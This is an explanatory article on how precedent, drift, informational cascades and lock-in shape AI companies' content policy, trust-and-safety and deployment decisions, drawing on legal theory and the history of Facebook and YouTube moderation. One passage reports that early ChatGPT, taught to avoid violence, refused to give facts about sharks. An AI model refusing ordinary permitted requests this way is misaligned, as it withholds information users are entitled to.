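# Precedent in AI safety decisions: consistency, drift and the persistence of early mistakes

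## What is a precedent in an AI company's safety decisions?

A precedent is an earlier decision that a later decision-maker treats as a reason to decide a similar case the same way. The term comes from law, where courts cite past judgments, but many organisations that regularly handle similar cases develop some version of the practice. Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, face such cases daily. Their staff decide what a chatbot may say, which users lose their accounts and whether a new model is safe to release, and the company's earlier decisions can shape any of these choices.

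Content policy is the set of rules on what users may post or what an AI model may produce. A typical question is how a chatbot should respond to a request for a tobacco company's business plan. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the company's public rulebook for its models, includes this case. The approved answer supplies the plan, while the disapproved one begins by pressing the user on the ethics of the business.

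Trust and safety means the staff and systems that enforce content policy and handle abuse. For example, a reviewer might examine an account that an automated filter flagged for writing scam messages, then decide whether to leave it alone, warn the user, ban the account or report it to the police.

Deployment review is the assessment a company makes before releasing an AI model or feature. If a new model does slightly worse than the current one on a test of refusing dangerous requests, for example, the company has to decide whether to release it anyway, delay it or add a safeguard. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), a short overview, covers safety tests before release, along with usage policies and automated detection backed by human review.

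Content moderation involves far more decisions than model release. In a talk that Iyer published as *Transcript* (2024), Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content policies and later led trust and safety at OpenAI, spoke of moderators making a thousand decisions a day. A company reviews a major new model perhaps a few times a year. A single release decision can therefore strongly influence later ones, because there are few others to look at.

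### How a precedent differs from a rule and a habit

Unlike a rule, which covers a class of cases in general terms before they arise, a precedent starts as one case with its own facts and outcome, and later decision-makers have to work out which other cases it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* illustrates the difficulty with a court that held a manufacturer liable after someone fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it. The ruling could apply only to drinks, to everything people consume, or to any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Likewise, the tobacco example might settle only tobacco, or gambling and alcohol too, or every lawful business. AI models can also apply what they were taught too broadly. According to Willner, OpenAI had taught the first version of ChatGPT to avoid helping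 with violence or describing it graphically, and the model then refused to give facts about sharks.

A court can decline to follow a precedent in two ways. It can distinguish the precedent by pointing to a relevant difference in the new case, or overrule it by openly rejecting it, so that it no longer guides later decisions. Distinguishing has limits, which legal theorists have tried to capture in formal models. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a court cannot distinguish a precedent using a fact that was also present in the earlier case, because that would imply that the earlier court got the balance of reasons wrong.

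Habit and experience also lead people to repeat earlier decisions, but for different reasons than precedent does. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), Schauer gives the example of boiling an egg for six minutes and liking the result. He boils the next egg for six minutes because he learned from the first that six minutes is the right time. Someone acting from habit would do the same without thinking about the earlier egg. A cook who suspects that five minutes would be better can try it, but a judge may have to follow an earlier ruling even if she suspects it was wrong.

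Schauer distinguishes "vertical" precedent, which comes from a higher court, from "horizontal" precedent, which comes from the same court's past decisions. The distinction applies fairly well to companies, though few people in them are bound as tightly as a judge. A contract reviewer is expected to follow a ruling from the policy team. A release committee has much more freedom with its own decision from last spring, and may give it weight only because the committee would have to explain departing from it.

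### The forms precedent takes without a court

AI companies have no law reports, so earlier decisions reach later ones by other routes.

**Worked examples in guidelines.** The tobacco case is a worked example. OpenAI usually pairs a request with a good and a bad response, picks hard requests near an important boundary, and includes only a few examples. The company compares the need for such rulings to the way case law supplements a written constitution. Some of the examples may never have come up with a real user, but they work as precedents once people reason from them to new cases.

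**Labelled training data** consists of examples that people have marked with the right answer so that a model can learn from them. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that training data works in AI as precedent does in law, since past patterns constrain the next answer in both. The comparison is useful but loose, because a judge can name the case she is following and explain why another does not apply. A conventional moderation filter, in Willner's description, only indicates that a post roughly resembles others that people removed. The past decisions are on file, but nobody can identify which one determined the result.

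A case library is a store of past decisions that people or models consult. A simple example appears in the forum thread *Have you assembled a moderator team?*, where one contributor describes a private area in which moderators post questions about specific situations, leaving a record for next time. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has a far more elaborate version. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Golden Set" of posts labelled by experts, against which the company scores both human reviewers and AI models. Other companies put already decided cases back into the ordinary review queue to see whether reviewers get them right. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), a professional body for the field, explains this method in *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*. Both kinds of test treat the recorded decision, meaning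 the outcome stored with a past case, as the correct answer.

**Thresholds carried over from earlier cases.** A team picks a score above which a filter blocks a message, and the team building the next product uses the same number. The number is in the code or a settings file, but the reason for it may not be written down anywhere, and that reason may have depended on who used the first product.

Earlier releases can serve as a baseline, which is what a company compares a new model or product with when judging its added risk. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a team could call a new set of instructions for an AI reviewer ready once it scores 5% higher than a single non-expert human on a measure that combines catching violations with avoiding false alarms. If the baseline is the previous model instead of the human, the test becomes whether the new model is at least as safe as the old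 one. This comparison doesn't show whether the old model was safe enough.

All of these leave some written trace, but much precedent does not. TSPA's *Policy Development* notes that a young platform's first rules may rest on unwritten norms and on what more mature companies allow. The Integrity Institute's *Mapping the Ethical Dimensions of Trust & Safety Work* makes the more general point that the institution around a decision-maker covertly shapes what counts as a reasonable decision. It is enough for somebody in a meeting to remember that the company allowed something similar last year. Such precedent lasts only as long as the people who remember it stay in their jobs. Willner said that people in Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety teams stayed about nine months on average.

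### One post, decided four times

Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, considers the widely accepted principle of treating like cases alike nearly empty until someone specifies what makes cases alike. Here, inconsistency means different outcomes for cases that are alike in every respect the rules count as relevant.

A company lets users publish what they write with its chatbot. Its rule bans material that helps people commit fraud but allows warnings about fraud. In January a user posts a warning about phone scams aimed at the elderly, including the full script that one caller used. Ana, a reviewer, removes it because a fraudster could use the script. The same week a different user posts identical text, and another reviewer, Ben, leaves it up because it is plainly a warning.

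That is inconsistency between reviewers, and it is common even among experienced people. Willner described twelve Facebook employees, each with a year's practice, who separately sorted suspected child abuse material into what to report and what not to report. They agreed about 40% of the time. Presumably he was counting the items on which all twelve agreed, since with only two options the average pair would have agreed on at least 45%. To compare pairs of reviewers fairly, Tian and colleagues use a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck:

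κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two reviewers who agree on 80% of posts, when they would agree on 50% by chance, have a kappa of 0.6. Reviewers with a high kappa can still all make the same mistake, for instance because, as TSPA suggests, a training update never properly reached their office.

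Back at the company, a team leader adds Ben's ruling to the reviewers' notes, and it becomes a precedent. Over the next year, reviewers keep finding reasons not to apply it. They remove one warning because it names a real bank, another because the script is longer than the warning, and a third because the script is too easy to copy. Each decision is defensible, but by March of the second year they are removing almost anything with a script in it. When the original text turns up again, Carla removes it.

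Ben and Carla reached opposite results on the same words under the same rule, which is inconsistency over time. The published rule still allows warnings, so there is also now a gap between stated rule and practice. The cause is drift, a gradual change in the applied standard that nobody decided on. Willner's account of moderators helps explain drift, because they read the rules, use them a few times, and then rely on an approximate memory until someone corrects them. Similarly, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match its published rules, partly because training lags behind changes to the text.

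That summer the company uses the past year's removals to train a filter and build a test for new reviewers. In December the policy team finally rewrites the rule. Going back to Ben's reading would mean relabelling the data, retraining the filter and replacing the test, so the team bans usable scripts whatever their purpose. It publishes the new rule with a date and deletes Ben's ruling from the notes. When the post appears again, Dev removes it.

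Ben's precedent has been openly overruled, so the difference between his decision and Dev's is no longer an inconsistency. But the strict practice survived largely because of what the company had built on it. This is lock-in, in which an early decision persists because later ones build on it, whether or not it was right. Carla and Dev did the same thing to the same post, but only Dev was applying an announced change. To tell drift from a change of policy, a company therefore has to know which rule was in force as well as what was decided.

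Dated rulebooks help with this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is dated October 27, 2025, and OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change by requiring it to be explicit. Pinterest also measures the effect of each policy change by having experts relabel its existing Golden Set under the new rules and comparing the two sets of labels. The company separately reruns the same model with the same instructions on an unchanged set, so that a shift in the results points to a technical fault. However, if the experts' own reading of the policy drifts, the reference labels drift too.

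### The case for precedent and the case against

The first argument for precedent is that two people who post the same text should get the same result. This argument is strongest when several answers would be acceptable and what matters most is choosing one and keeping to it, as with many borderline posts. Precedent also lets people predict decisions and plan around them, and it saves work. OpenAI says specific guidance condenses many judgment calls and reduces variation across similar prompts. Past cases are useful even to someone who does not intend to follow them. The legal scholar Emily Sherwin argues that consulting them gives judges a broader view of a proposed rule's effects.

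The argument against following precedent is that the earlier decision may have been wrong. If a company bans one user unfairly, that is no reason to ban the next one; in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Equality does not demand the repetition of mistakes." People's expectations are not enough to justify following a precedent either, because a past decision creates a legitimate expectation only if the institution already has a practice of following its decisions, or some independent reason to do so. Precedents can also become outdated. TSPA warns that old test cases may not resemble what reviewers now see, and Willner said that moderation filters often lag behind current policy, since each change means retraining people and then collecting thousands of their new decisions. Courts accept some wrong results for the sake of stability, but a company that can correct a mistake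 by editing a document has less reason to do so, at least until other things depend on the mistake.

It is hard to observe how these arguments balance out inside AI companies, because the companies publish few of their internal rulings. OpenAI says that its public rulebook leaves out some internal policy distinctions. TSPA says that platforms have usually kept detailed enforcement guidelines private because abusers would exploit them, they change often, and lawyers worry about litigation. Facebook, whose early rules grew out of individual rulings, is an exception and has published its guidelines. Staff can seldom provide the missing information. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), which draws on workshops with 33 moderation professionals, points to strict non-disclosure agreements and fear of layoffs, and says that most research on platforms rests on assumptions about how the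 work is done. Much of the evidence on precedent therefore comes from comparable settings, including courts, social media, laboratory experiments, and the approval of medical devices and space flights. These settings differ from AI companies in important ways, for example in that courts publish their reasons.

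## When does following earlier decisions correct errors, and when does it preserve them?

A reviewer who follows an earlier ruling because her company expects her to can repeat it even when she sees that it was wrong. If she follows it because she thinks the earlier reviewer probably got it right, she may never discover the mistake. Legal theorists have modeled the first situation and economists the second, and both kinds of model are simple enough to work through by hand.

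### How an earlier ruling binds

Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, looked for the logic by which a decision in one case constrains later courts but leaves them some freedom in new circumstances. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, developed this account. They treat each case as a list of factors, which are facts that count for one side or the other. The decision-maker picks an outcome and gives one or more factors on the winning side as the reason. This ranks the reason above all the losing side's factors in the case. Later decision-makers may decide as they like, as long as they don't contradict an earlier ranking.

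Suppose a platform has to rule on a photograph of a bombed street with bodies in it. The graphic content counts for removing the image, and its news value counts for keeping it. The reviewer keeps it and gives news value as her reason, which puts this ranking on record:

news value > graphic

The next week someone posts a photograph of a train crash that is also graphic and newsworthy. The first ruling put news value above graphic content, so the reviewer has to keep the photograph even if he thinks that ruling was a mistake.

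Then a photograph arrives that is graphic and newsworthy and also shows the face of an identifiable child. Removing it implies a new ranking:

graphic + identifiable child > news value

No earlier ruling compared news value with this combination, so the reviewer may treat the picture differently from the bombed street and take it down. He may also leave it up. But if he leaves it up because of its news value, he ranks news value above the combination, and later reviewers can no longer use the child's presence as a reason to treat such pictures differently.

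The reason he gives also determines which later cases his ruling covers. If he removes the picture only because it shows an identifiable child, later reviewers must also remove a newsworthy picture of an identifiable child that isn't graphic. If he removes it because it is graphic and also shows an identifiable child, they can decide that case either way. If the log contains only the word "removed", they can't tell which reason he meant.

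Horty and Bench-Capon treat the rule behind a ruling as defeasible: it holds until some further factor defeats it. Reviewers can therefore limit a bad precedent, but only when the new case differs in a relevant way. The model assumes that everyone agrees on the list of factors and on which side each one favours, but in practice people argue about both. It also applies whether or not the first decision ranked the factors correctly. If that decision wrongly ranked news value above graphic content, the model requires reviewers to repeat the error whenever those two factors recur on their own, until somebody overrules the decision.

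### Following because others were probably right

Many reviewers follow the last ruling even though they have no duty to. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, explain how this can be sensible for each person and still leave a group stuck on the wrong answer. In one of their examples, an academic paper is submitted to one journal after another. A referee who knows that another journal rejected it should lean a little towards rejection, since the earlier referee presumably had grounds. After two rejections she should lean further. Eventually a referee will reject the paper whatever she thinks of it. She is then in an informational cascade, in which people's decisions no longer depend on their own information.

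A numerical example shows how quickly this happens. Several reviewers rule on the same post, one after another. Before anyone reads it, "keep" and "remove" are equally likely to be correct. Each reviewer's own reading of the post is right 70% of the time. Each sees all the earlier rulings but not the reasoning behind them, and she follows her own reading if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first reviewer has no earlier rulings to go on, so he follows his own reading of the post. Suppose he keeps it. If the second reviewer agrees, she keeps it too. If she thinks it should go, her reading and his ruling cancel out, so she follows her own reading and removes it. Either way, her ruling reveals what she thought. Now suppose that both kept the post and the third reviewer thinks it should go. Two readings outweigh one, so he keeps it. The fourth reviewer can work out that the third would have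 kept it regardless, so she learns nothing from his ruling. Even if she thinks the post should go, she faces the same two-against-one choice and keeps it, as does everyone after her.

If the first two reviewers disagree, their rulings cancel and the process starts afresh with the third. The outcome locks once one answer is two rulings ahead. (Two matching rulings in a row are not always enough: after remove, keep, keep, the lead is only one.) In each fresh pair, both reviewers are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the remaining 0.42 they disagree and the next pair starts again. The chance that the group locks on to the wrong answer is therefore

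0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 15.5%

A single reviewer would be wrong 30% of the time, so precedent roughly halves the error. But if eleven reviewers had read the post independently and voted, the majority would have been wrong only about 7.8% of the time. Reviewing in sequence does worse because the outcome locks early, with a 58% chance that it has locked after two rulings and an 82% chance after four. Reviewers who come later still read the post correctly 70% of the time, but their rulings no longer reflect their own readings, so a hundred identical rulings may contain the judgment of only two people.

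The result depends on details such as how people decide when the evidence is balanced. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' version, they toss a coin. Someone whose own evidence contradicts the first ruling therefore sometimes follows it by chance, and later people cannot tell this from real agreement. The table shows the chance of a wrong outcome under each arrangement.

| Accuracy of each reviewer's own reading | One reviewer alone | Precedent, ties go to own reading | Precedent, ties go to a coin toss | Majority of 11 independent reviewers |
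|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 30.8% | 36.8% | 24.7% |
| 70% | 30% | 15.5% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 20% | 5.9% | 14.3% | 1.2% |

All of these figures hold only if reviewers make their mistakes independently. Colleagues who learned the policy from the same misleading slide will tend to misread the same posts, and then neither precedent nor voting helps much. The figures also depend on accuracy staying fixed, though people may take more care over a ruling they expect to last. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would cut the error under precedent from 15.5% to 5.9%. But a reviewer who will follow the record whatever she finds has little reason to read the post.

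Finally, the calculation assumes that reviewers give earlier rulings the right weight. A reviewer who overrates her own judgment will break with the record more often. She will be wrong more often as a result, but her decisions will give later reviewers something to learn from. Some AI models make the opposite error. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that they move towards the outcomes stored with past cases even when an experimenter has flipped those outcomes.

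### What can break a cascade

A cascade is based on very little evidence, so a little more can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only what their predecessors did with people who also see what their predecessors privately knew. When people can see that private information, enough contrary information changes the decision. A company could get much of this benefit by having reviewers write down their own view of a post before they look up earlier rulings. Someone checking the log might then find forty "keep" rulings in a row, with twenty-eight of the reviewers having initially thought the post should be removed.

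Another remedy is to delay the influence of precedent. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a group may do better if its first few members decide without seeing each other's choices, and only later members see those choices. In the example above, eleven blind readings followed by a vote would set the wrong precedent 7.8% of the time. The company would pay for eleven readings instead of the two to four that usually precede a cascade, but the extra expense might be reasonable for a ruling that will govern thousands of posts.

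Contrary to ordinary practice, the best-informed person in the model is also more useful late in the sequence than at the start. Suppose a senior reviewer who is right 75% of the time rules first, followed by colleagues who are right 70% of the time. Each colleague should defer to him even when she disagrees, because his reading is more reliable than hers, so the outcome is wrong 25% of the time. If he were only as accurate as the others, it would be wrong 15.5% of the time. An expert who rules later can overturn a cascade, but to outweigh two matching rulings from 70% reviewers, her own reading has to be right more than about 84% of the time.

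New public information has a similar effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues considered 1,000 people deciding in sequence, each with a private reading that is right 75% of the time. Without outside information, the group ends up in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal along the way, no more accurate than a single person's reading, raises that probability to 0.86, and ten such signals raise it to 0.98. For a moderation team, a signal might be a successful appeal or a report that a post it kept up had led to harm. The calculation assumes that everyone receives such news and acts on it, but moderators often do not hear what happened after they ruled.

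### Agreement among courts

*Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum 1999) applies the same reasoning to appeals courts. In its model, each court has some private information about how the supreme court would read the law and also sees what other appeals courts have decided in similar cases. Those decisions are persuasive but not binding, and later courts rely on them more and more. The paper's example is a provision that six US circuit courts had found constitutional before the Supreme Court struck it down. Daughety and Reinganum add that higher courts rarely review a question on which the lower courts agree, so herding also makes correction of the result less likely.

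The litigation over the Coal Act, a 1992 law that made coal companies pay for retired miners' health care, fits this pattern. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Chater*, Judge Selya described one company's constitutional objections as "retreads which have taken their lumps" in five other circuits, and his court rejected them as well. In 1998 the Supreme Court held the act unconstitutional as applied to certain coal operators, according to a later U.S. Department of Justice filing. The vote was five to four, so the lower courts' "error" may have been only a failure to predict one justice's vote. Their agreement also doesn't prove that they followed one another, since six courts reading the law independently might have reached the same view.

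The point about review can be applied to companies with more confidence. A team that sends only disputed posts to its policy experts will never send them posts decided in a cascade, because the reviewers in a cascade all agree. Measures of agreement between reviewers, such as the kappa statistic, will also be high if the reviewers can see the earlier rulings.

### Drift by small steps

A cascade holds a standard in place. Precedent can also move a standard, if each decision becomes the reference point for the next. Suppose a release committee approves any product whose risk exceeds that of the last approved product by no more than 10%. After ten approvals, the risk it will accept has grown by a factor of

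1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

If a committee may approve any product up to 1.1 times as risky as the last one approved, the permitted risk can more than double by the eighth approval. It can reach 2.6 times the original after ten approvals and 6.7 times after twenty. Every committee along the way can apply the rule honestly, and none of them decides to accept 2.6 times the original risk. The first committee might well have refused a proposal to do so. A committee can prevent this drift simply by comparing every product with the original one, which keeps the limit at 1.1 times the original risk however many products it approves.

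Risk rises by the full factor of 2.6 only if every product uses its whole allowance. If each adds 5%, ten approvals raise the risk by a factor of about 1.6. If some products are safer than their predecessors and the committee takes those as the new reference, the standard tightens. Compounding therefore matters most where there is steady pressure in one direction, such as competition to release sooner. Even without an explicit allowance, a rule that each product must be "no worse than the last" permits the same growth if the company's tests cannot detect an increase in risk of less than 10%. Regulators of medical devices and managers of the space shuttle programme relied on comparisons of this general kind.

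In the simplest version of Horty's model, a factor is either present or absent, so the ruling on the bombed street immediately covers every image that is graphic and newsworthy, including images far worse than anything the first reviewer had in mind. Researchers later added "dimensions" to the models because some aspects of a case can favour a party to different extents (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2021). If graphic content is a matter of degree, the ruling covers only newsworthy images that are no more graphic than the bombed street. Reviewers don't have to accept anything worse, but they may still choose to accept a slightly worse image, which then becomes the new limit.

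### When the first case is a strange one

The cascade calculation treats the first ruling as right or wrong about a single post. But a precedent also supplies a reason that later reviewers apply to other posts, and the reason may be bad even when the result was good. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argues that deciding real cases may regularly produce such reasons. He starts from two remarks by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who praised the common law because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards" but also warned that great cases and hard cases make bad law. Schauer suspects that this warning applies to ordinary cases as well, and not only to exceptional ones as Holmes thought, because any case a judge has to decide will dominate her attention.

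The reviewer who kept the photograph of the bombed street may have been thinking about how important it is for people to see what happens in a war. "News value" was a natural reason to give. But most of the later posts that fit it might be crash videos posted for clicks. The quality of the rule depends mainly on how it handles those videos, and she had none of them in front of her. Schauer adds in his 2005 working paper of the same title that the immediate case can also lead a court to overestimate how typical that case is. The problem remains even if the court explains its decision without announcing a rule, because any reason is more general than the decision it supports.

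Schauer argues that the case at hand distorts a rule when that case is unrepresentative of the cases the rule will cover, so a typical first case would do little harm. There is some reason to expect atypical first cases, because the posts that reach a company's senior staff tend to be ones that a journalist asked about or a prominent user appealed, which are not a random sample.

Writing rules in advance often doesn't avoid the problem. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue in *The Trouble with Cases* that regulators increasingly write general rules after notorious and unrepresentative events, which then dominate the rules. They attribute this to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A company that rewrites its policy the week after a scandal risks the same bias as a judge deciding one vivid case.

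Sherwin credits consulting past cases with giving judges a broader view, which would offset some of the distortion caused by the case being decided. Blasi discusses hypothetical cases, which may distort less because they lack real people and details. A judge can also invent them to offset the pull of the case at hand. On that view, the invented examples in a company's guidelines have an advantage over its real rulings. In *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?*, Shahshahani uses formal models to study when a court will bend the law to avoid a hardship. He finds this more likely when the case is important or close to the border of legality. He also finds that a litigant who picks cases strategically can improve the law more than random selection would, even if her preferences are far from the ideal rule, as long as she has only modest influence over the selection.

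### Why the order of decisions matters

Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001) examines what happens after the first ruling. An outcome is path dependent when how people reached it shapes what it is. Hathaway distinguishes three forms of path dependence and finds all of them in the common law.

Under increasing returns, each decision makes another of the same kind more likely. In the phone-scam example, strict removals made further strict removals more likely once the company had trained a filter on them. In the evolutionary form, the law changes in bursts between long periods of little change, and each burst modifies existing law instead of starting over.

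Sequencing can affect the outcome when several people choose among several options, a few at a time. Suppose a three-person committee must choose between banning graphic war images, putting them behind a warning screen and allowing them freely. One member ranks the options ban, warning, allow. Another ranks them warning, allow, ban. The third, who thinks nobody reads warnings, ranks them allow, ban, warning. If the committee first compares a ban with a warning, the ban wins by two votes to one. When someone later proposes allowing the images, that beats the ban by two to one, and the committee ends up allowing them. If the committee had first compared a warning with allowing the images freely, the warning would have won and then lost to the ban. The same people with the same opinions reach opposite policies because they vote in a different order. Precedent makes the result permanent by treating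 the option that lost first as closed. The effect depends on preferences that run in a circle, as these do. If one option beats each of the others, it wins in any order.

Hathaway concludes that, other things being equal, courts should consider loosening their duty to follow precedent where they expect path dependence to be especially harmful. Bell, in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, observes that the scope for change depends on how "embedded" an approach is, meaning how many other parts of the law rely on it. As more comes to rely on a mistaken rule, the rule does more damage and becomes harder to remove. The least disruptive time to re-examine a ruling is therefore before anyone has trained a filter on it, but that is also when there is the least evidence of how it is working.

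Precedent can also hide the need to re-examine a decision. *The Path Dependence of the Law* attributes this to precedent reducing how much judges have to justify. A judge who notices nothing new about a case can cite the earlier one, so she has fewer chances to discover that conditions have changed.

### Can distinguishing repair the law?

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Evolution of Common Law*. The judges in their model want the law to reflect their own policy preferences. They cannot overrule a precedent they dislike, but with some effort they can distinguish it by making the outcome depend on a fact that the earlier rule ignored. The law still improves on average, because each distinction makes it more precise by adding a relevant fact, and the biases of different judges tend to cancel out over time. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this the Cardozo theorem,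 after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo. Any single distinction may still make the law worse.

This result differs from the cascade model's mostly because Gennaioli and Shleifer's judges see new cases with new facts, which they write into the rule. In the cascade example, every reviewer sees the same post and can only repeat or contradict the last ruling, so whatever she knows is lost once she follows it. The optimistic result therefore requires new facts that bear on the right answer and judges whose biases differ. The reviewers in the phone-scam example were all biased toward removal, so every distinction they drew led to it, and the precedent ended up covering almost nothing.

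Gennaioli and Shleifer's companion paper, *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), finds that overruling works less well than distinguishing. A judge who replaces one cut-off with another adds no new fact, so the rule shifts back and forth depending on who is deciding and rarely settles on the efficient answer. This finding assumes that judges overrule to impose their own preferences. The argument against overruling is much weaker when a company drops a ruling because it has learned what harm the ruling did, since the company is then adding information.

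## How did Facebook's moderation rules grow out of individual rulings?

Facebook opened in 2004 and for its first five years had no team that specialised in deciding what users could post. The staff who handled complaints worked from a list, about a page long, of things to delete, such as pictures of Hitler and of naked people, with no reasons given. Charlotte Willner, who moderated content there at the time, recalled that her training mostly amounted to being told to take down anything that made her feel bad.

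In late 2009 Facebook formed a team of about twelve moderation specialists. One of them, Dave Willner, drafted roughly 15,000 words of rules. He started from the one-page list and his experience of applying it, and tried to work out the logic the decisions already followed. Holmes described the common law as developing in much the same way, with courts deciding cases first and working out the principles afterwards.

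Facebook needed written rules partly because its moderators no longer had much in common. The early ones were mostly recent graduates in California judging posts by people like themselves. In 2010 the company began sending some of the work to a contractor in Hyderabad, India. It gave its moderators there fairly precise nudity rules, but a list of banned sexual poses ended with a general instruction to remove anything else that felt sexual. Within a day or two the new moderators were taking down pictures of people kissing.

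Willner's remedy was to write rules about things a moderator can see. You can't tell people to delete photos of ugly clothes, he explained, but you can tell them to delete photos with orange hats in them. Jud Hoffman, who ran the policy team, did something similar for threats of violence. A threat counted as credible if it gave any three of four details: time, place, method and target. A message about stabbing a named woman at a particular party met the test, but a promise to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve did not.

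The internal rulebook later grew to more than eighty pages. In the talk that Iyer transcribed, Willner estimated that five or six pages is the most a moderator can realistically apply from memory.

### From a disputed post to an exception

In *Facebook v. Sullivan*, the law professor Kate Klonick describes Facebook as updating its rules "somewhat like a common law system", in response to new facts and outside criticism. The comparison fits the policy staff who wrote the rules better than the moderators who applied them. Ordinary moderators used rules and worked examples that the policy staff had written with earlier disputes in mind, and Facebook didn't expect them to look up how colleagues had decided similar posts. A ruling therefore affected later cases only if someone added it to the rules or examples.

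An early case at YouTube shows how one ruling could change the rules. In 2007 a user uploaded an untitled video of four men beating a man in a cell, and moderators removed it under the rule against gratuitous violence. Journalists and protesters then told the company that an Egyptian activist, Wael Abbas, had posted it to expose police abuse. Nicole Wong, the lawyer in charge of YouTube's content policy, had the video restored, and her team wrote an exception to the violence rule.

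Wong's team distinguished the video, in the legal sense, from ordinary violent footage because it documented a human rights abuse, which the original rule had not taken into account. But an exception introduces new terms, and the next disputes are about what those terms cover. In 2009 YouTube had to decide whether to remove a video of an Iranian protester dying from a gunshot wound, which showed a political event but not a beating in a cell. The company kept it up for its political significance and changed its guidelines again.

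Facebook's rules accumulated in the same way. Early in 2012 a moderator leaked two successive manuals written by oDesk, a contractor that moderated posts for Facebook. They are the contractor's version of Facebook's rules, but they show how quickly the details changed. The later manual lists revisions to the rules on animal insides, bodily fluids, caricatures of protected groups, and the difference between the flag of Kurdistan and that of the PKK, a Kurdish militant group. It is hard to imagine anyone drawing up that list in advance. Hoffman said the difficulty was reacting quickly to each new situation without reversing the policy every week.

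### Breastfeeding photographs

Facebook removed photographs of women breastfeeding under its ban on nudity, and by 2008 the removals had attracted press criticism. Some of the women affected organised a campaign, partly on Facebook. The company changed its removal criteria more than once over the following years. In June 2014 it stopped removing breastfeeding pictures merely because a nipple was visible, about five and a half years after British newspapers had covered the mothers' complaints.

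In the talk Iyer transcribed, Willner attributes the delay to the difficulty of getting a large workforce to separate nudity that counts as breastfeeding from nudity that merely has a baby in the picture. A moderator needs to know, for example, whether the exception still applies when the baby has stopped feeding, or when the mother is wearing nothing at all. Willner says that whether mothers should be able to post breastfeeding photographs was never a very interesting policy question. He had a stake in this account, since he helped write the rules, but it explains why the company could accept the campaigners' main point and keep removing some of their photographs.

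The same ban led to disputes over a doll's nipples in 2010 and a nude by the painter Gustave Courbet in 2011. Art was harder to handle than breastfeeding because there are, in Willner's words, no "art pixels", and nothing visible in an image makes it art. Moderators have to know which pictures society regards as art, so applying an exception for art depends more on their memory and education than on what they see.

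The campaign over breastfeeding corrected the treatment of one kind of picture, but it didn't change the original presumption that a visible female nipple breaks the rules. *Our approach to newsworthy content*, a page from Facebook's parent company, Meta, describes a Brazilian politician's post about a fire at a historic cinema. The post included a short clip from the film *Xica da Silva* in which a woman's nipples are visible. Meta allowed the post only by granting it special permission, on the grounds that its public interest outweighed the potential harm.

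### Newsworthy violence

Facebook's early test for gore was whether a picture showed a person's "insides on the outside". Under oDesk's manuals, pictures of crushed heads and limbs were allowed as long as no insides were visible, and graphic pictures were not exempt for being newsworthy. Hoffman and Willner had refused to create a general exception for newsworthy posts.

The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 tested that refusal. According to *Facebook v. Sullivan*, three versions were circulating of a photograph of a man in a wheelchair whose leg had been torn open below the knee. One was cropped to leave out the leg, another showed it less prominently, and the third clearly showed the bone. The rules required moderators to remove the third, although several news outlets had published it. A member of the policy team argued that Facebook should treat the picture as gore because it would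 do so if the picture came from anywhere else. Executives disagreed and restored the posts.

The policy team had good reason to object to an exception for news. Someone would have to decide whose news counts, and an American company is likely to find an attack in Boston more newsworthy than one in a country its executives rarely think about. But the executives could see that the rule was suppressing a picture that newspapers had judged fit to print. Their decision settled the dispute but did not become a general rule, so moderators had no authority to apply the same reasoning to the next photograph.

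Six months later, the public pressed Facebook to remove graphic material instead. The BBC reported that Facebook was allowing videos of beheadings, and one that showed the killing of a woman caused an outcry. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Facebook Removes Beheading Video, Says It Will Tighten Rules* (2013) reported that the company took the video down and promised stronger enforcement against the glorification of violence. The two outcomes are compatible, since a picture of a bombing victim can inform people without glorifying the attack. But Facebook still had no general rule on how much graphic material news value could justify.

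Facebook wrote one of its rules after a dispute over "The Terror of War", a photograph often called "Napalm Girl", which shows a nine-year-old Vietnamese girl running naked from a napalm attack. In September 2016 the Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted it, and Facebook removed it, probably for nudity, and suspended his account. It also removed copies posted by Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, and by Espen Egil Hansen, editor of the newspaper *Aftenposten*. Hansen published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, on the paper's front page. Within hours Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, admitted a mistake and promised to rewrite the rules.

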